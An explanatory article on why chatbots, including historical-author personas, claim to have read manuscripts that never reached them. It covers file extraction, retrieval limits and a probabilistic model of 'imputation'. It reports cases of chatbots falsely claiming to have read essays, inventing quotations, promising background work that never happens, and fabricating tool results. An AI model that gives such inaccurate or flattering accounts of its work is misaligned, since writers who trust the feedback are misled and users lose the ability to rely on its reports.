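# Why chatbots playing historical authors claim to have read manuscripts they never received

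## The false claim of having read a manuscript

Writers use chatbots, programs that answer written messages, to get comments on drafts. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a statistical model of text built from a very large body of writing. Some services let the writer choose who appears to be commenting, such as a writing coach, a subject expert, or an author who died decades ago. Occasionally, a chatbot claims to have read a manuscript that the model never received and comments on its chapters and characters, sometimes with supposed quotations.

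Users who discover that the claim is false tend to call it lying. Whether or not that word fits, anyone with the right records can check whether the model received the manuscript. The way a chatbot gets its input explains why users so easily get this wrong.

### What a model receives and what it produces

A language model takes in a sequence of text and computes what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given sequence the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow, the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model computes again with the longer sequence. Write $c$ for everything the model receives before it starts, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the reply. Then

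$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t \mid c,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

In this formula, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on $c$ and the tokens before it. An unpublished novel can affect the reply only if it is in $c$, whereas a published classic may also have been in the training data. The formula includes no check for truth, so "I have read your novel" has a probability like any other sentence. Once that sentence is in the reply, the probabilities of all later tokens depend on it too.

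$c$ is usually called the context. It is all the text a model receives for one reply, including instructions, the conversation so far, inserted files and the results of any tools. The app's software assembles a new context for each reply, normally by copying in the earlier messages, although on screen a chat looks like a correspondence with someone who remembers it.

The context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever built the chatbot and is normally hidden from the user. A short one might be "You are Virginia Woolf. Stay in character." A model's persona is the character it speaks as because of its instructions or training. The polite general assistant that greets new users of OpenAI's ChatGPT is also a persona, although few people think of it as one.

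A tool is a function outside the model, such as a file reader or a web browser. The model produces a request in a set format, and the app's software runs the function and adds the output to the context. If a user sends a link to a manuscript, the context contains only the web address until a tool fetches the page. If a user attaches the manuscript as a file, software has to extract the text and insert it into the context. This can fail at several points while the user's screen still shows a paperclip and a file name.

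The last term is post-training, the stage that follows a model's first round of training. Developers first train a model on general text, which makes it good at continuing documents of every kind. They then use ratings from people or automated graders to shape how it answers. Post-training is why a chatbot answers a question, whereas a model fresh from its first round might continue with more questions in the same style. A good part of a chatbot's manner also comes from this stage, including how warmly it responds to other people's drafts.

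### *Winter Harbour*, a constructed example

No real user or product stands behind the following example. A woman has finished her first novel, *Winter Harbour*. She opens an app on which users talk with historical figures, chooses Virginia Woolf, and writes that she has attached her novel and would like to know what Mrs Woolf thinks of chapter three. The app accepts the file and displays its name, but the text goes no further. When the model produces its reply, the context holds this:

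- a system prompt telling it to speak as Virginia Woolf;
- a few earlier pleasantries about the weather and the difficulty of finishing things;
- the woman's message, with the title, the word "attached" and the question about chapter three.

The chatbot, replying as the historical author, praises a chapter it never received. It compliments the grey patience of the water, says the heroine's silences carry more than her speeches, and suggests that the last paragraph could be cut. The woman who wrote the chapter is delighted but a little puzzled, because it is set in a solicitor's office in Leeds during a July heatwave and nobody in it is silent for long.

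Everything in that reply could come from the title, Woolf's known tastes and general knowledge of literary fiction. A novel with winter and a harbour in its title probably mentions cold water, early chapters tend to develop a heroine, and the advice to trim an ending suits almost any chapter. Because the manuscript is not part of $c$, each possible reply has the same probability for every novel the woman might have attached. The reply would have been just as likely to praise the water if she had sent a thriller about customs fraud under the same title.

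The choice of Woolf makes the false statement harder to notice. The real Virginia Woolf founded the Hogarth Press with her husband Leonard in 1917 and read manuscripts that writers submitted to it, so reading a stranger's novel and having opinions about chapter three is in character. If the persona mentioned a television programme, the user would see at once that something was wrong, but "I have read your chapter" seems plausible. Users rightly discount a lot of what a persona tells them, and nobody is misled by a remark about this morning's walk on the Sussex downs. The remark about chapter three is different because the woman means to revise her book based on it.

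### Four false claims

The complaint that a chatbot "didn't read my book" covers at least four different false statements. Each has a different cause and requires a different check from the writer.

- The chatbot claims to have read a text that never arrived. *Winter Harbour*, as told above, is a case of this. The check is whether any of the text was in the context.
- It claims to have read all of a text that arrived in part. Suppose the app had inserted the first forty pages of the novel, and the reply judged the shape of the whole, ending included. The comments on the opening might be accurate, and their accuracy would lend credit to the rest.
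- It quotes lines that are not in the text. This can happen even when the entire novel is in the context. The writer can settle the matter by searching her own file for the quoted words.
- It claims to be working on the text in the background. The persona asks for a few days with the manuscript and promises a full report by Thursday. In an ordinary chat app the model computes nothing between one reply and the next, so on Wednesday no reading is going on.

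A chatbot can make several false claims of this kind in one conversation. It will often also invent quotations from a manuscript it never received, and a writer who notices that a quotation is invented still does not know whether the chatbot had all of the text, some of it or none.

There are documented cases of each, involving general assistants and one coaching persona, but none comes from an app for talking with historical figures, such as Character.AI or Hello History. The cases are also anecdotes that people published because something had gone badly wrong. They show that these failures happen to real users with real drafts, but controlled tests are needed to measure how often.

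### Essays behind links

In the best-known case, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to link in a query letter to a literary agent. *Diabolus Ex Machina* (Guinzburg, 2025) reproduces the conversation in unedited screenshots. ChatGPT responded to the essays as a reader would, but after some exchanges she began to doubt that it was reading anything. A July 2025 repost of her account lists, among the signs that it had not read the essays, that ChatGPT quoted lines she had not written and claimed to open links that did not work.

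The broken links are better evidence than the invented quotation that the model had not read the essay. A model can invent a quotation even with some of the essay in its context, but a page that does not load supplies no text. In *LLMs*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus judged in June 2025 that the model "probably" was not reading the links. Screenshots can't support a much firmer conclusion, but a log of the tools that ran would settle whether it was.

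Guinzburg kept pressing, and ChatGPT eventually changed its account. The Ink's *Trickster chatbots, heretics in charge, seeing the light* (2025), a weekend reading list of 7 June, reprinted one of these later messages, in which ChatGPT wrote, "I didn't read the piece, and I pretended I had." It said it had based its earlier answer on the title, the context of her earlier pieces and a quick scan of whatever metadata was available. This is quite a plausible description of how one might fake a review, but it is weak evidence of what ChatGPT did, because the same process of prediction produced both the praise and the confession. The "quick scan" may also be invented.

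The exchange spread widely partly because the confession reads like a guilty person owning up. In another message, ChatGPT called itself careless and dishonest. Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, objects to taking this at face value. He argues that a model cannot lie because it has no intentions. In his view it confabulates, producing fluent statements without regard to whether they are true, and in Guinzburg's case it was simply predicting text that suited the conversation. Philosophers can debate whether a model might have something close enough to an intention for the word "lie" to apply. A writer sending a query letter does not need to settle that question, because the claim to have read Guinzburg's essay was false if the essay was not in the model's context.

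Another Substack writer tried the same thing after reading what was very probably Guinzburg's transcript. *When The Oracle Lies* describes how he gave GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's general model, a link to his essay "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" and asked for an analysis. The link led to an interstitial page, a screen that a website shows before an article. ChatGPT replied that it had pulled the article from Substack, then discussed his supposed thoughts about a 1984 television film of the same name. The essay was about building apps with AI and never mentioned the film.

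The false review probably came from a web search for the essay's title, which was in the link and is also the title of a film. The reply included references to Wikipedia and YouTube, which suggests that a search tool ran and returned pages about the film. ChatGPT therefore seems to have had plenty of material about the film in its context, and it presented this as the contents of the essay. When the author later pasted in the full text, ChatGPT wrote a summary that he grudgingly accepted, so it could evidently summarise the essay once it had the text.

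### A document without its comments

Marcus guessed that o3, a newer "reasoning" model (one that works through intermediate steps in text before it answers), would do markedly better in a conversation like Guinzburg's, partly because it could read at least some web links. His guess about links was reasonable, but each new way of supplying text has its own gaps, and six months later an even newer model made the same sort of claim about part of a file.

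*GPT-5.2 Lies About Reading your Documents*, which a writer at the University of Virginia published in December 2025, describes a small test of whether ChatGPT could read inline comments in a Word document. The writer wanted help editing a manuscript according to co-authors' notes. ChatGPT replied that it could read such comments. The writer then uploaded a short file about cats, with comments that mentioned a pet cat and her favourite toys, and asked for the edits. ChatGPT's answer discussed dogs, which the comments never mentioned. After the writer challenged it and tried the same file again, ChatGPT replied that it could not read embedded comments.

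The body of the document may well have arrived, but the comments seem to have been missing, and ChatGPT made up its own. This is harder for a novelist to notice than if the whole document were missing. A model that has the manuscript but not the editor's marginal notes can discuss the plot correctly, which gives the writer good reason to trust its invented account of the notes.

The same author asked two rival chatbots the same question. Google's Gemini 3 also claimed it could read the file but did not appear to do so on the first attempt, though it seemed to manage after a challenge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed the ability and returned a text with the right cat in it, along with a stuffed bird that chirps. A handful of attempts with one toy document is too little evidence to judge which product is better, especially now that newer models have replaced all three. The attempts are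 more useful as a warning against relying on a question that a careful user would naturally ask first, "Can you read this kind of file?" All three chatbots answered yes, and the author had to check what they returned to find out whether that was true.

### Dialogue the novelist never wrote

ChatGPT also comes in versions set up for particular jobs, which OpenAI calls GPTs. One of them, the Creative Writing Coach, is the closest of the documented cases to a literary persona. *Creative Writing Coach Hallucinating*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, is by a novelist who gave the coach a whole novel to review. The coach offered to make the dialogue sound more natural and gave an example from the book, in which a character named Labra tells her mother, in very stiff sentences, that she is perplexed by an encounter with a daemon in the forest. The coach criticised the speech as too formal for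 everyday talk and supplied a looser version in which Labra leans across the kitchen table and begins with "Mom".

Neither the speech nor the scene was in the novel. According to the novelist, this character never interacts with one of those spirits in the woods, and a search of the file for the quoted words found nothing. "I thought I might be going crazy," the novelist writes. The reaction is understandable, because the quotation came with the character's name and a kind of creature that apparently does exist in the book.

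The names suggest that at least some of the novel, or some of the conversation about it, was in the context when the model produced the speech. The novelist's search proves the quotation false, but the post doesn't show whether the model had the entire text at that moment. An app may insert only selected passages from a long file, so the model may have had no dialogue to quote when asked for a sample. But it may equally have had every page and still invented a line.

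The coach invented a bad line, attributed it to the novelist, correctly explained why it was bad, and fixed it. Its general advice, to use contractions and say things more directly, would help some writers, but the novelist couldn't apply it because the fault was in a sentence that only the coach had written. A less confident writer might have accepted the criticism about stiffness without searching for the line, and loosened real dialogue that was already fine.

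The post also claims, without evidence, that "slush editors", who sort unsolicited submissions for publishers and magazines, already use this software to screen novels. If so, the consequences change, because an editor who has not read the book cannot tell that a quoted line is not in it, and the author never sees the quotation that led to the rejection.

### Sixteen days of work on a book

Unlike the other cases, claims of background work begin as claims about the future. The chatbot promises a result, the user waits, and every later message about progress adds to the fiction. PC Gamer's *'I have been fooled'* describes a Reddit user who had spent two and a half months adapting stories from Indian mythology for a group of local children, and wanted ChatGPT to improve the flow of the writing and add illustrations. For sixteen days the user believed that ChatGPT was putting together a 700-page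 book, and then asked on Reddit how to download the finished file, supposedly 487 megabytes.

The file did not exist. According to the report, a typical chatbot produces nothing beyond the output the user sees, and the model does not keep working after its reply ends. The user's stories were real and the chatbot had seen them, but its claim about the work it was doing on them was false. The page count was probably made up too. The reporter guesses that ChatGPT promised 700 pages simply because that is a number that exists.

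The reporter doubted that anyone could believe such a thing for two weeks, so they asked ChatGPT for an illustrated *Moby-Dick*. ChatGPT listed what it needed in the tone of a cheerful project manager. After the reporter uploaded the text, it produced one sample page as a PDF, with placeholders for the pictures. For the full book, it asked more questions about preferences and said that its advanced PDF tools were "temporarily unavailable", but that they could settle more details in the meantime.

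This informal test shows more clearly than the original story how the belief starts. A user who has already downloaded a real sample page has some reason to expect the others. The excuse that a tool is temporarily down is plausible because software often goes down, so the user checks back the next day. The Reddit user's new rule was to go one page at a time and believe in a file only after receiving it. That is a good rule for this problem, but it would not have helped Guinzburg, who did receive something each time.

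The report mentions OpenAI's then new "agentic" system as a possible exception, which has become more important since. Some products now let a model run for a long time with tools and save files as it works, so a promise to deliver a report by Thursday may be true. Users of a persona app usually cannot tell whether the character runs on such a system, even if the character assures them that it does.

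### Feedback in the names of the dead

Grammarly, a grammar and style checker to which many universities subscribe, launched a tool called Expert Review in 2025. It was the clearest commercial case of feedback in the names of dead writers, but it had a different fault. The tool started from the user's own text, so no manuscript was missing. According to the product page, Grammarly's *Expert Review*, the user enters or pastes a text into Grammarly's editor and clicks an icon. The tool then analyses the text, picks experts to suit the subject, and shows suggestions "inspired by" them. Users could also type in the names of experts they wanted.

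The names caused the trouble. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026), the experts, living and dead, ranged from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to little-known academics, and had apparently not given permission. eWEEK's *Grammarly's AI Expert Review Sparks Backlash Over Consent* (2026), citing earlier reports in The Verge and Wired, noted that Grammarly's list included the historian David Abulafia, who had died on 24 January 2026.

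An executive at Superhuman, Grammarly's parent company, defended the feature by saying that it implied neither endorsement nor direct participation by the experts, and that they appeared because their published work was public and widely cited. This is hard to square with Grammarly's own page, which compares the tool to "having trusted expert reviewers by your side". The tool's presentation could imply participation more strongly than the page did, since The Verge found, according to eWEEK, that its comments in Google Docs could look much like those of an actual person. The Verge also found that some source links behind the suggestions led to spammy or mismatched pages, which casts doubt even on the modest claim that a given expert's work had inspired a given suggestion.

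On 11 March 2026, Superhuman announced it was disabling the tool. The same day, the journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action over the use of her name and the names of hundreds of other writers and editors. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, told Times Higher Education that the decision came before the lawsuit, that the tool had seen very little use, and that the legal claims had no merit. He also apologised and promised a redesign.

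A writer who gets a review from "Virginia Woolf" assumes that the text arrived and that the comments have some connection to Woolf. *Winter Harbour* involves both assumptions. In Grammarly's case, only the second was disputed, because users could rely on the text having arrived. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that the phrase "inspired by" was "just garbage", and that the company used the names to make the feedback feel more credible. If he is right, a famous name adds authority whether or not the text arrived, and it would add as much to the praise of chapter three as to good comments on a real draft.

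Kaag has a stake in this because he made a competing kind of product. He spent thirty hours recording his thoughts on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind, and its chatbot draws on those recordings word for word when a user reads the book with it. The comments therefore have a real connection to the person named. This works because *Walden* is a fixed and famous text, and Kaag is alive to talk about it. Virginia Woolf could not have recorded her thoughts on a new novel like *Winter Harbour*, so a Woolf persona has to generate its comments even when it receives the manuscript.

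## Where the manuscript is lost before the model sees it

To put an attached novel in the context, the app has to upload the file to a server, store it, extract its text and insert some or all of that text. *Winter Harbour* could have been lost at any of these steps.

If *Winter Harbour* is 94,000 words long, a model must receive about 125,000 tokens to have the whole book, since English prose takes roughly four tokens for every three words.

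### Upload and storage

Some apps have no upload function. A writer may still tell the chatbot that her novel is attached, because she pasted a link to it or attached it in a different app the day before. The context then contains only her sentence and perhaps a web address, which often includes a title, as the link to "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" did. A browsing tool may not help, because a draft in a private cloud folder usually requires a sign-in, and the tool then returns the text of the sign-in page.

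Apps limit the files they accept. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, free users can upload three files a day, and ChatGPT displays an error when a user's storage is full, so the writer knows the upload failed. Manuscripts are seldom too long to upload, since the limit in OpenAI's *Library for ChatGPT* is two million tokens per document, sixteen times the length of *Winter Harbour*. But ChatGPT can place much less text in the context than it accepts in an upload.

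A stored file also needs processing before the model can search it. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, a guide for developers building their own chatbots, advises checking that processing has finished before requesting a reply. For files attached to a conversation, the system waits up to 60 seconds. A file that takes longer could be unavailable for the first reply but ready for the second, which would make the failure hard to reproduce.

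According to the same guide, the search index for an attached file expires after seven days without use, and later requests in that conversation fail. Because those requests produce no reply, the model can't falsely claim to have read the manuscript.

### From file to text

Most apps use a program called an extractor to convert a document to plain text. They could instead turn every page into an image for a model that can interpret pictures, but Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much. The writer sees her file as Word displays it, while the model receives the extractor's output, which can differ in content from what she sees.

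A Word file is a ZIP archive that stores the main text in one part and comments, footnotes, headers and footers in separate parts. Word displays them together on the page, but an extractor may read some and skip others. A skipped comments part could explain why ChatGPT discussed dogs when the comments in a test document were about a cat.

Li measured such losses in ten widely used open-source extractors. Li built office documents with a unique marker string in each of many places where text can sit, ran the extractors on them, and searched the output for the markers. A missing marker meant the extractor had dropped or altered the text in that place. Li also labelled whether a person opening the file in the normal view would see the text in each place.

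At least one extractor dropped visible text in 12 of these places: eight in Word documents, three in spreadsheets and one in presentations. All six extractors that handle Word files dropped something. Apache Tika missed one kind of visible content, while python-docx and unstructured each missed six, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Some extractors also dropped endnotes and tracked insertions, which are text added while Word's Track Changes feature is on. If a novelist has rewritten the end of a chapter this way and not yet accepted the change, some extractors will leave out her new paragraph.

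Li searched 2,229 real office files, including 1,000 Word documents, to find out how common the affected content is. Footers appeared in 56% of the Word documents, headers in 24%, footnotes in 13% and text boxes in 12%. Whether this content is lost depends on the extractor. The files came from the govdocs1 research corpus and national open-data portals, so novels were probably rare among them. Losing a novel's page numbers would do little harm, but a text box might contain a letter that is essential to the plot.

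Li does not list ordinary paragraphs among the parts of a Word file that are omitted, so the study explains how a model might miss a footnote or a revision, but not a whole novel. It also can't settle what happens in a particular chat app because, as Li points out, the companies do not document their extraction step.

Extractors also pass on text that a person cannot see in the normal view. Li found 19 places where they do this, and 7% of the Word documents contained hidden text. A quoted line that a writer cannot find on her pages may therefore occasionally be a real leftover in the file.

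A scanned book is more likely to be lost entirely. A scan is a photograph of each page, so an extractor finds no text unless someone has run character recognition on it. According to OpenAI's guide *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT interprets both text and images in a PDF attached to a message, but extracts only the text from a PDF stored in the permanent files of a custom GPT or a project. It does not process images inside other kinds of file, including Word documents. ChatGPT could therefore read a scanned typescript in an ordinary chat but get no text from the same scan in the permanent files of a custom GPT that plays Virginia Woolf.

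A damaged or unusual file can also produce garbled text, with missing accents or columns run together. The model then has some text to work from, and the strange characters may reveal the problem, whereas an empty result contains no such clue.

### Fitting a novel into the context

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. The Enterprise guide gives a window of 128,000 tokens, of which text from uploaded files can take up to 110,000. When a document is longer than that, ChatGPT inserts the first 110,000 tokens and leaves the rest in a search index.

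*Winter Harbour* would lose its last 15,000 tokens, or 12% of the book. These are about 11,000 words, including the ending. The chatbot's comments on chapter three could still be sound, and it would correctly answer a writer's test question about the opening. But its opinion of the final scene might not be based on the text, unless a search happened to retrieve that scene.

The loss is greater if she uploads two drafts of the same length and asks which is better. ChatGPT first splits 55,000 tokens evenly between the files, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to what remains of each. The model therefore receives 55,000 tokens of each draft, or 44%. OpenAI warns that these details can change without notice.

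The app, rather than the model, often sets the limit. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, accepts up to a million tokens according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, enough for eight copies of *Winter Harbour*. A persona app built on such a model may still send it only a few pages, because the app's operator typically pays for every token.

Many apps save tokens through retrieval, inserting only the passages of a long document that a search finds relevant. The software cuts the text into chunks and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When the user asks a question, the system turns it into a search phrase, looks for chunks that match in meaning or share keywords, and puts the best matches into the context.

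The share of the book that reaches the model is easy to work out. If a search returns $k$ chunks of $s$ tokens each from a book of $N$ tokens, the share is at most

$$\frac{ks}{N}=\frac{20\times 800}{125{,}000}=12.8\%.$$

This assumes that no two chunks contain the same text. In practice, neighbouring chunks often overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary keeps some of its surroundings. With an overlap of $o=400$ tokens, twenty chunks in a row cover only

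$$\frac{s+(k-1)(s-o)}{N}=\frac{800+19\times 400}{125{,}000}\approx 6.7\%.$$

So about 13% is the most that one search with these settings can supply, and the true figure may be close to half that.

The chunk size and overlap in this example match the defaults in *Vector Stores*, OpenAI's developer reference page. The figure of twenty chunks comes from the older file-search guide, which also gives a budget of 16,000 tokens. That guide covers an interface that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 26 August 2026, so the figure is less certain for current products. Developers can change all these settings, and other systems have lower defaults. OGX's *Vector Stores Configuration* gives a default maximum of 4,000 tokens of retrieved text, about 3% of the novel. Raising the maximum leaves less room for the question and the answer because, as Cloudflare explains to its developers, they share the window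 with the retrieved chunks.

Which passages reach the model matters as much as how many. Retrieval suits a question such as "Where does the solicitor first mention the will?", since the right passage probably contains those words or something close to them. "What do you think of chapter three?" is much harder to search for, because the words "chapter three" appear in the heading and perhaps nowhere else in the chapter, and no passage resembles a request for an opinion. OpenAI built its file search for search queries, so it listed better support for summaries among the improvements the tool still needed. According to the Enterprise guide, OpenAI's GPT-series models run one search per user message, while the o-series, which reasons before answering, typically runs two or three. Even three searches would not retrieve enough text to judge whether the middle of a novel drags.

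Sometimes no search takes place. In OpenAI's file-search system, the model controls when a search runs. A contributor to *File_search with max num results*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, points out that the model has no information about what the file store holds unless someone provides it. If the instructions are only "You are Virginia Woolf", the model may answer without searching, and the novel will not be in its context even though every earlier step worked.

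### Losing the file later

A manuscript can also reach the model and later drop out of its context. The novel takes up 110,000 of ChatGPT Enterprise's 128,000 tokens, which leaves 18,000, or roughly 13,500 words, for its instructions, the conversation and the next reply. A novelist talking at length with a simulated Virginia Woolf could use those up in an evening or two. After that, an app has to refuse new messages or shorten the context by removing older material or replacing it with a summary.

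If the novel drops out of the model's input but the recent messages remain, the model still has its comments on chapter three without the chapter itself. It can build on those comments and stay consistent with them, and the writer can still see the file when she scrolls up, so she has little reason to suspect anything.

Some of the model's reasoning may disappear even sooner. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Edward James Young's Shortform*, the text a model produces while reasoning does not carry over to later exchanges. Anthropic's newer models keep this text by default, but many older ones do not, according to documentation quoted in the same post. If a model made careful notes on the novel in its reasoning, it may therefore no longer have them when the writer asks the next question.

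### Two contexts for *Winter Harbour*

The woman who attached *Winter Harbour* lost all of it. Suppose the cause was a scanned PDF from which the app extracted nothing. The app could then give the model either of these contexts:

| Part of the context | No notice of the failure | Explicit notice of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | You are Virginia Woolf. Stay in character. | You are Virginia Woolf. Stay in character. |
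| Earlier conversation | Pleasantries about the weather and the difficulty of finishing things | Pleasantries about the weather and the difficulty of finishing things |
| Information about the file | (nothing) | The user attached "Winter Harbour.pdf". Text extraction failed. None of its text is available. |
| New message | I have attached my novel, *Winter Harbour*. What do you think of chapter three? | I have attached my novel, *Winter Harbour*. What do you think of chapter three? |

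In the left-hand version, the only mention of the file is the woman's statement that she has attached it, which she believes is true. The context would be exactly the same if she had forgotten to attach anything, or if the app had no upload function.

The model receives one continuous sequence of tokens, with no empty slot to mark where the manuscript should be. The absence of the book's 125,000 tokens is still a clue, and some models respond by asking for the text. But it does not prove that anything has failed, because in an app that uses retrieval, the manuscript is normally absent before a search.

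The notice on the right removes the ambiguity. It adds a couple of dozen tokens, and the software can produce it by counting the characters that came out of the extractor. For a book that arrives in part, the notice could read "This is the first 88% of the document." An error message on the user's screen is not enough, because the model receives it only if the app also copies it into the context.

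### Tool calls that return nothing

An app may instead give the model a file-reading tool and let it fetch the novel. If the tool returns an empty result, the context contains the model's request for the file but none of the novel's text. Reports from programmers in 2026 suggest that some models invent results in cases like this.

Many of the reports concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running on Opus 4.8. It can make several tool calls at once, and when one fails, the software may cancel the others, leaving their results empty or marked as cancelled. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (Yurukusa, 2026) summarises user reports from the product's public issue tracker. In one, the model invented the missing output and an instruction from the user after a batch was partly cancelled. In another, it began describing results before the tools had finished.

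Yurukusa gives further examples in *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (2026). One user asked for a flight price, and the model gave $891 a person while the search was still running. The search then returned about $645. Another user examined the raw log and found no record of a tool call the model claimed to have made.

In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, therealjhuber gives a first-hand account of a session in which Opus 4.8 twice reported an attack that never happened. The user then told it to write a summary of the session with no hallucinations. The model's draft said that a command had returned a long run of whole numbers, when it had returned an empty list. The model corrected the claim when it reread the draft. An empty list can be a valid result, but it leaves little to describe in a summary. The user suspects that the invented attack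 came from a project manual full of security warnings, much as the grey water in the *Winter Harbour* review came from the title.

These are all user reports, so they can't show how often the problem occurs. Yurukusa's two articles mostly retell other people's complaints, and the first also advertises a handbook on the subject. The model compiled much of therealjhuber's account from its own transcript. None of the reports involves a manuscript or a literary persona.

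An explicit notice that the manuscript is missing may not be enough to stop the model from claiming to have read it. In *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, Wu Long describes a report about OpenClaw, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. A user asked for a script that would read a data file and print basic statistics. The tool returned an error because the computer could not find Python, the language the script needed. The model had that error in its context, yet it replied with column names and row counts and said it had saved the script, although no such file existed.

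## Why a model reviews a text that is not there

The model in the OpenClaw case invented its results despite the error message in its context. A gap in the input therefore only partly explains a false review, which also depends on how the model fills the gap.

A language model produces likely text, and the likely response to a request for feedback is feedback. When someone writes "What do you think of chapter three?", the reply is usually an opinion of the chapter and only occasionally "You forgot the attachment".

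Most writing about books, such as newspaper reviews and forum posts, does not include the text of the books. A model trained on general text has therefore processed many confident opinions about chapters that appeared nowhere in the preceding text. This is an argument about what the training text looks like, not a measurement, but it makes a model's review of a novel it was never given much less surprising.

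### An average over possible manuscripts

Let $q$ be the writer's request, $v$ a manuscript she might have attached, and $a$ an answer. If only $q$ arrives, a model can still answer as if it had a manuscript, by weighing up all the manuscripts that might come with such a request:

$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_{v}p(a\mid q,v)\,p(v\mid q).$$

Here $p(v\mid q)$ is the probability that a request like this one comes with manuscript $v$, and $p(a\mid q,v)$ is the probability that a reader who has $v$ gives answer $a$. The claim is that the model's replies have roughly the probabilities they would have if it listed novels and added up the results, though it does not actually do this.

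Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, use this formula to explain why vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answer questions about images they never received. They call this imputation, the statistical term for filling in a missing value with an estimate. They assume, but do not prove, that the model fills the gap by averaging in this way, so the formula is a hypothesis that needs other evidence.

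Suppose that only three kinds of novel could be titled *Winter Harbour* and arrive with a message to Virginia Woolf. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of novel | Probability given the request | Chance that a review praises the water | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet literary novel by the sea | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Historical saga set in a port | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Anything else, such as a solicitor's office in Leeds | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

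The products add up to 52.5%, so about half of all replies would praise the water. The woman's actual book belongs in the bottom row, where such praise is very unlikely, but that row adds almost nothing to the total.

Drawing a reply from this average is mathematically the same as picking one plausible manuscript at random and then drawing a review of it. A false review can therefore be a specific, coherent review of some novel other than hers, rather than a bland reply that suits every kind of novel a little.

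The review also becomes more committed as it goes on, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the reply that already exists, the weights on the possible manuscripts change to

$$p(v\mid q,y_{<t})\propto p(y_{<t}\mid q,v)\,p(v\mid q),$$

where the sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Once the reply has praised the water, the quiet novel by the sea rises from 70% to 80% (42 divided by 52.5), and the bottom row falls from 10% to about 1%. The remark about the heroine's silences then follows easily, since heroines in that sort of book are often silent. By the third sentence the model is reviewing a fairly definite novel that nobody wrote.

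The same formula explains why the reply so rarely mentions that the file is missing. A reader who has the manuscript almost never says that none came, so the chance of that answer is close to zero in every row of the table, and so is the average. A model can only give the honest answer if "nothing arrived" is one of the possibilities it considers. If this possibility has a probability of 5%, and a reader in that position would mention the problem nine times in ten, the honest reply appears in 4.5% of cases. A clear notice that text extraction failed should raise the 5% to nearly 100%. The OpenClaw case shows that even this does not always work, so the formula at best approximates what models do.

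### Why vague praise convinces and quotations fail

Suppose a false review makes three general remarks, each of which fits 60% of the novels that might have that title. If the remarks fit or miss independently, the chance that at least one of them fits is

$$1-(1-0.6)^3=1-0.064\approx 94\%.$$

So a writer will almost always find something in the review that is true of her book. All three remarks fit only about 22% of the time, but a wrong remark won't necessarily make her doubt the review. If a critic calls her talkative heroine silent, she may wonder whether she failed to get the character across.

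Assuming that the three remarks are independent overstates the chance that at least one fits. They describe the same imagined novel, so if the guess about the setting is wrong, the guess about the heroine is probably wrong too. If the remarks always fit or miss together, the chance that at least one fits is 60%. If a fit for one remark only makes a fit for the others more likely, the true figure lies between 60% and 94%. Even 60% is high for a reviewer with no access to the book.

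A fitting remark is weak evidence that the model had the text. If a real reader's general remarks fit 90% of the time, a fitting remark is only 1.5 times as likely from a real reader as from a model without the manuscript. Three fitting remarks, again treated as independent, are about 3.4 times as likely. A writer who was undecided at first should then be about 77% confident that the chatbot had her chapter. Three accurate compliments in a row probably feel like much stronger proof.

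An invented ten-word quotation, by contrast, is almost certain to be absent from the manuscript. Even if a model without the text had a one in ten chance of guessing each successive word of a real sentence, which is generous, its chance of matching all ten words at any one place would be one in ten billion. *Winter Harbour* has 94,000 words and so about 94,000 places where a match could start, which makes the chance of a match anywhere in the book roughly one in 100,000. The novelist who searched for Labra's speech about the daemon found that it was not there. Very short quotations are an exception, because phrases such as "she said nothing" appear in many novels.

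The model has no reason to avoid quotations on this account. Real reviews contain them, so likely reviews do too.

### What ordinary training rewards

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the usual training objective penalizes this habit less than one might expect, given that a model that ignores its input should do badly.

During training, a model receives a question with an image and has to predict the correct answer. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. With enough training, the best model that uses the image reaches an average loss of $H(A\mid Q,V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once both question and image are known. The best model that ignores the image reaches $H(A\mid Q)$, the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The difference is

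$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q),$$

which is the information that the image adds about the answer. If the question already gives most of the answer away, this number is small, and so is the penalty for ignoring the image.

For example, suppose the answer to a set of yes-or-no questions about X-rays is "no" nine times in ten, and the image always settles the answer. A model that never uses the X-rays can give "no" a probability of 90%. Its loss is then only 0.47 bits per question higher, on average, than that of a model that reads them perfectly, and it is right 90% of the time if it always answers "no". If the answers were evenly split, ignoring the image would increase the loss by a full bit per question.

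Models can answer many real test questions about images without seeing the images. In the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues studied, at least one of five models answered 46% of the questions correctly this way. But having the image raised accuracy by anywhere from about 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the area. The claim that training barely penalizes a model for ignoring its input therefore holds for only some material.

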